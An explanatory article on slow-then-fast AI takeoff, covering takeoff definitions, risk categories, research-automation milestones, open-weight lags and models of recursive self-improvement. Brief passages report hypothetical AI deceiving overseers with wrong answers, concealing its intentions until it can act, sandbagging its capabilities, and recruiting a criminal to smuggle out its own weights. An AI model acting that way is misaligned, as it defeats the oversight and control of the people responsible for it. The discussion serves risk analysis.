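# Slow-then-fast AI takeoff and how AI risk divides between its two phases

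## Takeoff speeds and the sources of AI risk

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world become transformative. People who study AI risk have disagreed about the speed of takeoff for almost two decades, partly because speed affects how much warning anyone would get. The idea of a slow-then-fast takeoff combines two views that used to compete. AI improves gradually for years, while firms, governments and the public all come to use it, and then improves very rapidly once AI systems can do most AI research themselves. Some people add that the main danger changes when the fast phase begins.

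### Duration and continuity

The words "slow" and "fast" suggest duration, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used them that way in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Much of the argument, though, has been about whether progress is continuous, which is a separate question. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to separate the two. It counts progress as discontinuous when it switches to a new mode of growth, so that a graph of AI capability, or of its rate of improvement, shows a step. Weapons have developed in both ways. Early guns were in some ways worse than crossbows and improved through centuries of separate inventions. The improvement sped up enormously in the industrial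 revolution, but without a break. Nuclear weapons arrived in one step, because a fission bomb does nothing until every part of the design works. Powered flight also came abruptly, which the essay attributes mostly to how few people were working on it, whereas many people work on AI.

Continuous progress can still be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a commentary on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, where height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the slope is still very steep. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. That is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, and the commentator had previously called this kind of takeoff "slow".

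AI progress can be gradual relative to its inputs yet fast in calendar time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will not leap as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually, but they assume no limit on progress per calendar year. If automated researchers supplied in one month the effort that used to take two years, two years' worth of improvement could arrive in that month and still count as continuous. Continuity lets a developer test its safety methods on each generation of systems and find the flaws before a much more capable generation exists, but acceleration leaves very little time to do so. Shah and colleagues think progress could be both continuous and accelerating,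 and they plan for both.

The label "slow" therefore misleads people. Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), points out that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner than a sharp one, because AI helps to improve AI throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody applies it seriously to AI research until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", and worries that policymakers who hear "slow takeoff" will conclude that they have plenty of time.

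### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

The definition of slow takeoff that AI researchers most often cite is based on economic growth rather than AI capabilities. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), proposed that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The same pattern should hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

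Some simple growth rates show how much this demands. The International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1 per cent for 2026, after 3.5 per cent in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1 per cent a year, output doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years it has to grow by about 19 per cent a year, six times the current rate, and to double in one year it has to grow by 100 per cent. Here are two invented economies that both start from ordinary growth:

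| Year | Economy A: growth | Economy A: output | Economy B: growth | Economy B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | | 100 |
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 | 5% | 108 |
| 3 | 12% | 122 | 10% | 119 |
| 4 | 24% | 152 | 20% | 143 |
| 5 | 48% | 224 | 100% | 286 |
| 6 | 96% | 440 | | |

In economy A, output more than doubles over four years, from 103 at the end of year 1 to 224 at the end of year 5. It doesn't come close to doubling within a single year until year 6, so the takeoff is slow. In economy B, output rises by just 43 per cent over the four years before the year in which it doubles, so the takeoff is fast. But people in economy B also see growth reach six times today's rate before that year begins, and people in economy A get only about one extra year.

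*A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes a similar point with a small model. Suppose that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that total output is the sum of human and AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was just over 1 per cent of human output. Total output slightly more than doubled over those four years, if ordinary growth in human output is included, so the takeoff just qualifies as slow. If AI output had grown tenfold a year instead, the takeoff clearly would not have qualified. The first one-year doubling would have begun when AI output was only an eighth of human output, so AI would have added no more than that eighth over the preceding four years.

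A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have little precedent. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for any period in which the economy doubled without first having doubled over an interval four times as long. It found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution does not qualify. Estimates of output in 4000 BC are rough, and two cases are little evidence either way.

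A slow takeoff does not rule out an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI until progress becomes almost vertical. Christiano expects one. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model disagreements about AI risk, lists Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the fast view, as agreeing on the explosion. They disagree about whether AI makes a sudden jump around human level even without improving itself. In the same comparison, the economist Robin Hanson expects neither the explosion nor the jump, but still foresees an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. In an interview quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Christiano said that people working on AI safety roughly agree that progress will have exploded by the time human-level AI exists, and that they disagree about the period before it. He thinks that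 AI capable of producing, say, 50 per cent growth will probably come years before AI capable of producing 100 per cent, and that the world will have changed very substantially by then.

Christiano's slow takeoff contains both a gradual phase and an explosive one. The slow-then-fast trajectory divides at a different point, when AI takes over AI research. This may not show up in world output immediately, because a jump in AI capabilities inside one company over a few months could be well under way before any economic statistic moved.

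### Four sources of risk

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, but which withstand its overseers' scrutiny. They use "know" very broadly, to cover both a plan to deceive and a bias that training has left in the system like an instinct.

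In an accident, which Shah and colleagues call a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

Structural risk is harm that comes from incentives, competition and institutions as AI spreads, with no single culprit or faulty system. The category comes partly from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which objects that the usual division into misuse and accidents considers only the last link in a causal chain. Its main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. If AI made it much easier to track missile launchers and submarines, that confidence would weaken, and even a state with purely defensive motives would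 feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons, malfunction or misuse of AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have made much difference to the risk. If it would not, the conditions that created the risk matter more than the trigger, just as what made a slope so steep matters more than what set off the avalanche.

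Real cases mix these causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Future cases may also mix causes. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

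Writers also use these terms differently, which matters for any claim about which source of risk is largest. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "accident" covers any unintended behavior by an AI system, so it includes much of what later writers call misalignment. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use only three main categories (misuse, misalignment and "systemic" risk) and treat accidents as something that makes all three worse. Estimates of "accident risk" from 2019 and 2025 may therefore describe quite different things.

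### What it means for a risk to dominate

A source of risk can dominate a period in three senses. It can account for the largest share of the probability of catastrophe, or the largest share of expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Or it can be where extra effort helps most. The source that dominates in the first sense may not dominate in the second, because catastrophes differ so much in size. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never recover.

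This example uses made-up figures and leaves out accidents for simplicity. The fifth column gives the fraction of each risk that an extra billion dollars of work would remove.

| Source | Chance of catastrophe | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Risk removed by $1 billion | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6% | 1 billion | 60 million | 5% | 3 million |
| Misalignment | 2% | 8 billion | 160 million | 2% | 3.2 million |
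| Structural risk | 4% | 2 billion | 80 million | 10% | 8 million |

Misuse is the most likely cause of catastrophe here, misalignment has the highest expected death toll, and the next billion dollars would do the most good if spent on structural risk. The last result is sensitive to how much worse extinction is than the deaths it involves. Someone who thinks it is three times as bad, because future generations would never live, would triple the estimated benefit of spending the money on misalignment, to the equivalent of 9.6 million deaths averted, and would spend it there instead.

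People reason in these different ways, sometimes in the same document. Shah and colleagues leave accidents out of their safety plan because they think severe harm is significantly less likely to come from accidents than from misuse or misalignment, which is a judgement about probability. They leave out structural risks because the remedy often lies in new norms or institutions, so an AI developer can do little about them. This is a judgement about where a developer's effort helps, and a government could reasonably decide to include structural risks while agreeing about the size of every risk.

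The shape of takeoff affects which dangers have time to develop. Grey and Segerie suggest, in a diagram they describe as illustrative, that some courses of AI development would bring long periods of potentially catastrophic risk and others the sudden appearance of existential risk. A slow-then-fast takeoff could bring the first and then the second. Under the proposed division of AI risk, misuse and structural risk dominate while progress is gradual and widely shared, and misalignment dominates once AI systems do most AI research and progress jumps.

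## What counts as a slow-then-fast trajectory

Dividing AI risk this way makes sense only if AI development has two distinct phases. A trajectory counts as slow-then-fast if AI improves gradually until it can do most AI research, and automated research then speeds up progress so much that years of advances arrive within months. During the slow phase, AI capabilities must also spread widely from the leading developers to other firms, governments and the public.

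The spread of capabilities is part of the definition because a gradual phase inside one secretive laboratory would carry little of the risk that people assign to it. Hardly anyone would have the means to misuse AI, and few institutions would feel any pressure from it. The cause of the jump also matters, because if progress sped up when governments tripled their spending on chips, people would still be designing each new system and would have some idea of how it worked.

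### Steady, sudden and smoothly accelerating progress

Other trajectories can look similar for part of their course. The table compares them using invented figures. Each entry gives the progress made in one calendar year, measured by how many years human researchers would need to make it without AI.

| Year | Steady progress | Sudden jump | Smooth acceleration | Slow-then-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
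| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 20 | 7.6 | 14 |
| Total | 6 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 20.7 |

Steady progress could still transform the economy, but it has no fast phase. In the sudden jump, AI is of little use to anyone before year 6, so until then there is nothing to share and little to misuse.

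Smooth acceleration is harder to tell apart from a slow-then-fast trajectory. The pace grows by half every year, so year 6 is much faster than year 1, but no year stands out from the one before it. The point where a graph of this growth seems to bend upwards depends on the scale of the axes. In the slow-then-fast column, the pace rises by less than half each year until year 6, when it rises sevenfold. Both worlds end up in about the same place, but by the end of year 5 the smoothly accelerating world has made 13 years of progress and the slow-then-fast world fewer than 7. People in the slow-then-fast world therefore enter the last year with much less experience of powerful AI.

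These two columns differ in degree, and there is no agreed cut-off between them. "Years of progress in months" gives a rough minimum pace. Two years of progress in six months is four times the normal pace, and one year of progress in one month is twelve times.

### How the idea arose

The slow-then-fast idea grew out of a dispute about whether a powerful technology must have slightly less powerful forerunners. Christiano, who defined slow takeoff by the growth of world output, argued that the world would have very powerful AI before it had incredibly powerful AI. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that this would be true in some sense but thought it might not matter. His example was the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, a pile built at the University of Chicago. He wrote that an almost critical pile had existed "one hour earlier", and that earlier nuclear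 systems had produced little net power.

Such a small difference matters because each atom that splits in a pile releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split leads on average to 0.9 more, a chain that starts with one atom dies out after about 10 splits. At 0.99, it dies out after about 100. If the builders then change the pile by a few per cent, they can raise the average to 1.01. The chain then doesn't die out, and its thousandth generation has about 20,000 times as many splits as the first.

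Yudkowsky thought AI would have thresholds of this kind, some of which would depend on the world as much as on the technology. An AI system that could hide only 95 per cent of what its actions meant would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but it would act once it could hide everything. Yudkowsky therefore expected the economy to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, which, judged by its effects, is the sudden jump in the table.

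The pile is a good analogy for the threshold but a poor one for the years before it. An almost critical pile is nearly useless as a source of power, whereas AI that can do half of a researcher's work is very useful, and its developer can sell it to millions of people who are not researchers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano making a related point, that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. On that view, the acceleration starts well before AI can do research unaided.

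Others in the debate later noticed that both accounts could be true of one timeline, since "slow takeoff" mostly describes the time before AI can do research and "fast takeoff" mostly the time after. One objection is that AI systems doing research may at first add only slightly to what human researchers achieve, and that further improvements may then get harder to find. In that case the boundary would be blurred, and there might be no jump at all.

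Davidson's 2023 model measured takeoff as the calendar time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Assuming AI reached the second point this century, Davidson's median estimate was about three years, with a one-in-four chance of less than a year. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson called them far from robust, and thought at the time that AI could not yet readily do even 1 per cent of tasks.

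The measured period probably begins after AI research has already started to accelerate, because that research would become automatable earlier than the rest of the economy. The measure therefore doesn't locate the boundary between the phases. Davidson guessed that when AI could do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, it would already have taken over 20 to 40 per cent of those in AI research and made that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. When he counted only tasks within AI research, which made the period begin earlier, the chance of getting from 20 to 100 per cent within three years fell from 50 to 30 per cent.

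### Capability in the laboratory and diffusion outside it

Davidson's measure concerns what AI could do, and actual use might take much longer. If AI systems were aligned with human aims, Davidson expected them to take about ten years to go from doing 20 per cent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 per cent, because of regulation, caution and resistance from workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

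AI research is probably where this delay is shortest. A laboratory can use its own system as soon as it works, with no customers to persuade and few regulations to satisfy. The jump could therefore happen in a handful of companies while most of the economy is still adopting the previous generation of AI.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest way to measure how quickly capabilities spread. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better, so an open-weight model could count as having caught up even if its score was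 slightly lower. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure, based on a different index of benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A proprietary model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The 93-day figure doesn't show that the gap has narrowed since May, because a snapshot taken a month after a major release will usually show a smaller gap than a five-month average. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell another day behind each day after that.

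Other comparisons give longer lags. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to the truth because developers can tune their models to a public test. On tests of hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Reports also differ somewhat on the trend. Semafor's article describes the gap in hacking ability as closing, while Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the general gap widening.

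Capabilities have also spread between states. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Most people can also pay to use a leading model on the day its developer releases it. By any of these measures, the condition that capabilities spread widely was met in 2026.

Followers would probably stop keeping close to the leader during a jump. A 93-day lag equals three months of progress at the normal pace, but two and a half years' worth at ten times that pace. The followers could automate their own research too, but only once they had a model good enough to do it, and by then the leader would be years ahead, measured at the normal pace. The leader might also stop releasing its best models. Davidson pointed out that a company able to automate AI research might prefer to use its resources to improve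 its AI rather than sell it. Some developers catch up partly by training on the outputs of rival models, which they can't do with an unreleased model. If the jump ended after a few years' worth of progress, the followers could close the gap again.

### Why outsiders might miss the jump

Published comparisons can include only released models. Epoch warns that the leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka warns that they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company stopped releasing models as its research took off, the public record would show a slowdown, and open-weight models would appear to be catching up.

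Economic effects might not reveal the jump either. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, Yudkowsky gives two reasons for this. Governments can delay the use of moderately powerful AI, and an AI system with hostile aims might pretend to be less capable than it is. Even without deception, steady progress can look sudden to people who have no good way to measure it. The essay gives the example of an AI system whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

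Sarma and colleagues call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They think AI laboratories could judge this far better than outsiders relying on indirect signs. They also expect companies to be reluctant to share such figures, because of competition and the fear of regulation or bad publicity. Only a few hundred people may therefore be able to judge whether the world is still in the gradual phase.

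### Where to put the boundary

The fast phase has no exact start date, because self-improvement has no single starting moment. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges this in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which self-improvement has clearly begun. By then, people are increasingly out of the loop, progress is accelerating, and observers can expect the acceleration to continue through what would once have been many years of progress.

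The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several milestones that could mark the boundary between the slow and fast phases. The earliest is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says AI reaches when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

A company can fail this test even when AI writes most of its code. Suppose its engineers could produce 100 units of software a month without AI and 300 with it, and its AI systems could produce 60 without human direction. Even if AI wrote nine-tenths of the code, the company would rather give up AI than its engineers, because the engineers could produce more on their own. It would have an Automated Coder only when its AI systems could produce more than 100 units on their own.

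The forecasters originally measured how far away an Automated Coder is by the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to estimate the multiple by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They subtract one from this multiple, because a multiple of one means no help, and work out how long the remainder takes to double. For example, a rise in the multiple from 1.5 to 2 is one doubling, because the remainder goes from 0.5 to 1, and a rise from 2 to 3 is another.

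An Automated Coder is probably too early a boundary. Writing code is only part of AI research, and people might still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. If coding took half of all research time, and AI made it instantaneous while the other half took as long as before, research would only double in speed.

The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) covers the rest of the work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. People might still be useful at that point. If the best human team could produce 100 units of research, the AI systems 110, and both together 150, the company would have a SAR but would still have good reason to keep its human researchers. Mowshowitz sets a stronger requirement, using the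 term for AI that can fully automate AI research.

The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* uses the name Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) for a system that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. This would be a late boundary between the slow and fast phases, because AI could transform AI research while it was still worse than a good barrister at law. Mowshowitz also expects a company with a SAR to use it to build a TED-AI soon afterwards. TED-AI is therefore more likely to result from the fast phase than to start it.

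| Milestone | Comparison that defines it | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI without the company's engineers, against the engineers without AI | Late in the gradual phase |
| SAR | AI researchers alone, against the world's best human researchers without AI | Near the boundary |
| TED-AI | AI against top human experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks | During or after the jump |

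SAR is the best marker of the three because it concerns the activity that is supposed to cause the jump. But progress could accelerate sharply before a SAR exists if people and AI work unusually well together. A SAR could also arrive without causing much of a jump, for instance if human and AI researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. A company that wanted to know which phase it was in would therefore have to track its pace of progress as well as its AI's abilities.

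### Late 2026 as a test case

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories, while people still directed the research. This is evidence of heavy reliance on AI, but it falls well short of a SAR. It doesn't even establish that these companies had an Automated Coder, as the example of the company with 300 units of software shows.

The pace of progress also supports this, though less clearly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. That is close to what Davidson expected when AI had taken over 40 per cent of the cognitive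 tasks in AI research.

Progress at Anthropic had therefore begun to speed up further progress, but a doubled pace fits only one year of progress into six months. Fitting two years into six months requires a fourfold pace, which is above even the top of METR's range. So if the trajectory is slow-then-fast at all, late 2026 is at the end of the gradual phase.

The pace of AI progress would double at some point under either a slow-then-fast trajectory or smooth acceleration, so telling them apart would depend on how long the later doublings took. If the pace doubled once a year, there would be no natural place to divide the phases, and priorities would have to shift gradually. If each doubling took much less time than the one before, the pace could go from twice the old rate to sixteen times within a few months, and anyone with access to the company's figures could easily see the boundary.

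## Why automating AI research could produce a jump

A feedback loop within AI research determines whether each doubling of the pace would come sooner than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because ideas get harder to find and research can run short of inputs other than researchers. A jump requires the automated workforce to grow faster than these difficulties do.

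### How the loop works

The loop starts when AI systems take over research that people used to do. A developer can get more research done by running many copies of one system. The copies find better training methods, more useful data and more efficient code, and the developer uses these to build its next system. That system might do the same research with half the computing power, which would let the developer run twice as many copies on the chips it already has. Or it might be a better researcher. Either way, the developer has a larger effective workforce to build the system after that.

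Older technologies also help with their own development. Engineers use computers to design faster chips, but a faster chip doesn't produce more engineers. Once AI does all the research, every improvement enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one.

That workforce could be very large. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would amount to 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of people who do this work at leading companies.

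The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on automated researchers, leaving none for customers. And 20 million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because many would duplicate each other's work and all would need chips for experiments.

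### A model of the loop

Most analyses of the loop adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be the quality of AI software, so that doubling S means getting the same performance from half the computing power. Let L be the amount of research labour. The growth rate of software, g, is then

g = k · L^λ · S^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate unless the workforce grows.

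The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. If software has improved at a constant rate while the workforce has grown steadily, the extra labour must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty. This happens when software grows r times as fast as labour, so researchers can estimate r by dividing software's historical growth rate by labour's. If r is 1.4, software doubles 1.4 times each time research effort doubles.

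Now suppose that AI takes over all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers, so L grows in proportion to S. Substituting S for L in the equation gives

dg/dt = β(r − 1)g²

If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays the same. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, and the time it takes to become ten times as fast is

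t = 0.9 / (β(r − 1)g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the moment of full automation.

For example, if software initially doubles every six months, g₀ is about 1.39 a year. With r at 1.4 and β at 1, t is then 0.9 / (0.4 × 1.39), or about 1.6 years. The table shows the effect of changing these inputs.

| r | β | Doubling time of software at the start | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
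| 1.4 | 1 | 6 months | 1.6 years |
| 1.9 | 1 | 6 months | 0.7 years |
| 1.2 | 1 | 6 months | 3.2 years |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 6 months | 3.2 years |
| 1.4 | 1 | 12 months | 3.2 years |

So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how soon. If r stays the same, a lower β delays the jump, even though ideas then get harder to find more slowly. This is because λ has to fall along with β, so extra researchers add less.

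### Why progress could look ordinary until late

Automation will arrive gradually. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI does, weighted by how much each contributes to progress, and H the amount of human labour. A simple way to combine them is L = H^(1−f) · S^f. If H is fixed, progress accelerates only when f is greater than 1/r. This threshold is about 83 per cent if r is 1.2, 71 per cent if r is 1.4, and 53 per cent if r is 1.9. If r is 1 or less, even full automation is not enough.

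Below the threshold, AI still makes progress faster. If companies keep hiring at a steady rate and f stays constant, the pace eventually settles at (1 − f)/(1 − fr) times what it would have been without AI. With r at 1.4, this gives:

| Share of research automated | Eventual pace, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 |
| 40% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 15 |
| Above 71.4% | Keeps accelerating |

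Automating the first 40 per cent of research raises the pace by just over a third, while going from 60 to 70 per cent multiplies it by six. People could therefore see fairly ordinary progress as AI takes over most of AI research, and wrongly conclude that automating the rest would make little difference. The real path would be less neat than the table, because the pace takes years to settle close to the threshold and each newly automated task can also bring a one-off boost.

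The formula for L also assumes that plenty of AI labour on some tasks can partly make up for scarce human labour on others. If it can't, the threshold moves towards 100 per cent, and the work that people still do limits the speed of research, as in the earlier example of coding. If people still do a tenth of the work, research goes at most ten times as fast as before, however good AI gets at the rest.

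This objection to a jump is weaker than it looks, because a tenfold pace would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The limit also rises as AI takes over more of the remaining work, to 20 times when people do 5 per cent and 100 times when they do 1 per cent. Progress can therefore keep accelerating even if some human task is always holding it back. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models several research sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. Whether automation would advance that quickly is an open question. Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

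### Estimates of the returns to research

In many fields, including agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI software could have the same problem and still have an r above 1, as long as the difficulty of finding new ideas rises slowly enough.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI. They used the number of published papers to represent research effort and compared the growth in papers with estimates of how quickly software had improved. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, running from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models and including values well below 1 for both computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

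Papers are a poor measure of effort. For example, many language models rely on residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r comes out just under 1. But this measure omits everything that OpenAI learned from outsiders.

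Chan and colleagues used the estimates based on papers to work out how soon a jump would come. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They assume that software first doubles in 4.5 months, in line with recent progress. Each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and what is now a year's progress takes about five weeks. (The formula for t gives 15 months, because it lets progress speed up during the first doubling too.)

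The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that r stays constant, and that neither chips nor data runs short. It also depends on a surprisingly high λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume it makes progress at most twice as fast. If r stayed at 1.39, the formula would give 21 months instead of 15 with a λ of 1, and three and a half years with a λ of 0.5. Progress would still accelerate, but people would have much more time to notice.

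The equation also can't hold for long. With these numbers, the pace has risen tenfold after 15 months, a hundredfold about six weeks later, and becomes infinite within another week. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones designed the model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. It doesn't limit how much research people or machines can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. The equation is therefore more useful for judging whether an acceleration would start than for predicting how fast it would get.

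Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition in terms a company could measure, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They calculate that, if r is 1, acceleration sustains itself once each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain since early 2025 has been 9 per cent per point, which would put AI below the threshold.

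The finding that AI is below the threshold is much less secure than it sounds, because it depends heavily on r. If r were 1.9, as in the estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent and AI, at 9 per cent, would already have passed it. This is not good evidence that an explosion has begun, because the 9 per cent comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high.

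### Chips for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a million automated researchers shared the chips that a thousand people use now, most of them might spend their time waiting for access. How much this would slow research depends on how far better thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits how fast research can go.

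*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose between computing power and staff from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies shifted heavily towards it. Taken at face value, this suggests that they could easily replace staff with computing power and vice versa. It gives an estimate for σ of 2.58, which would make a software intelligence explosion possible.

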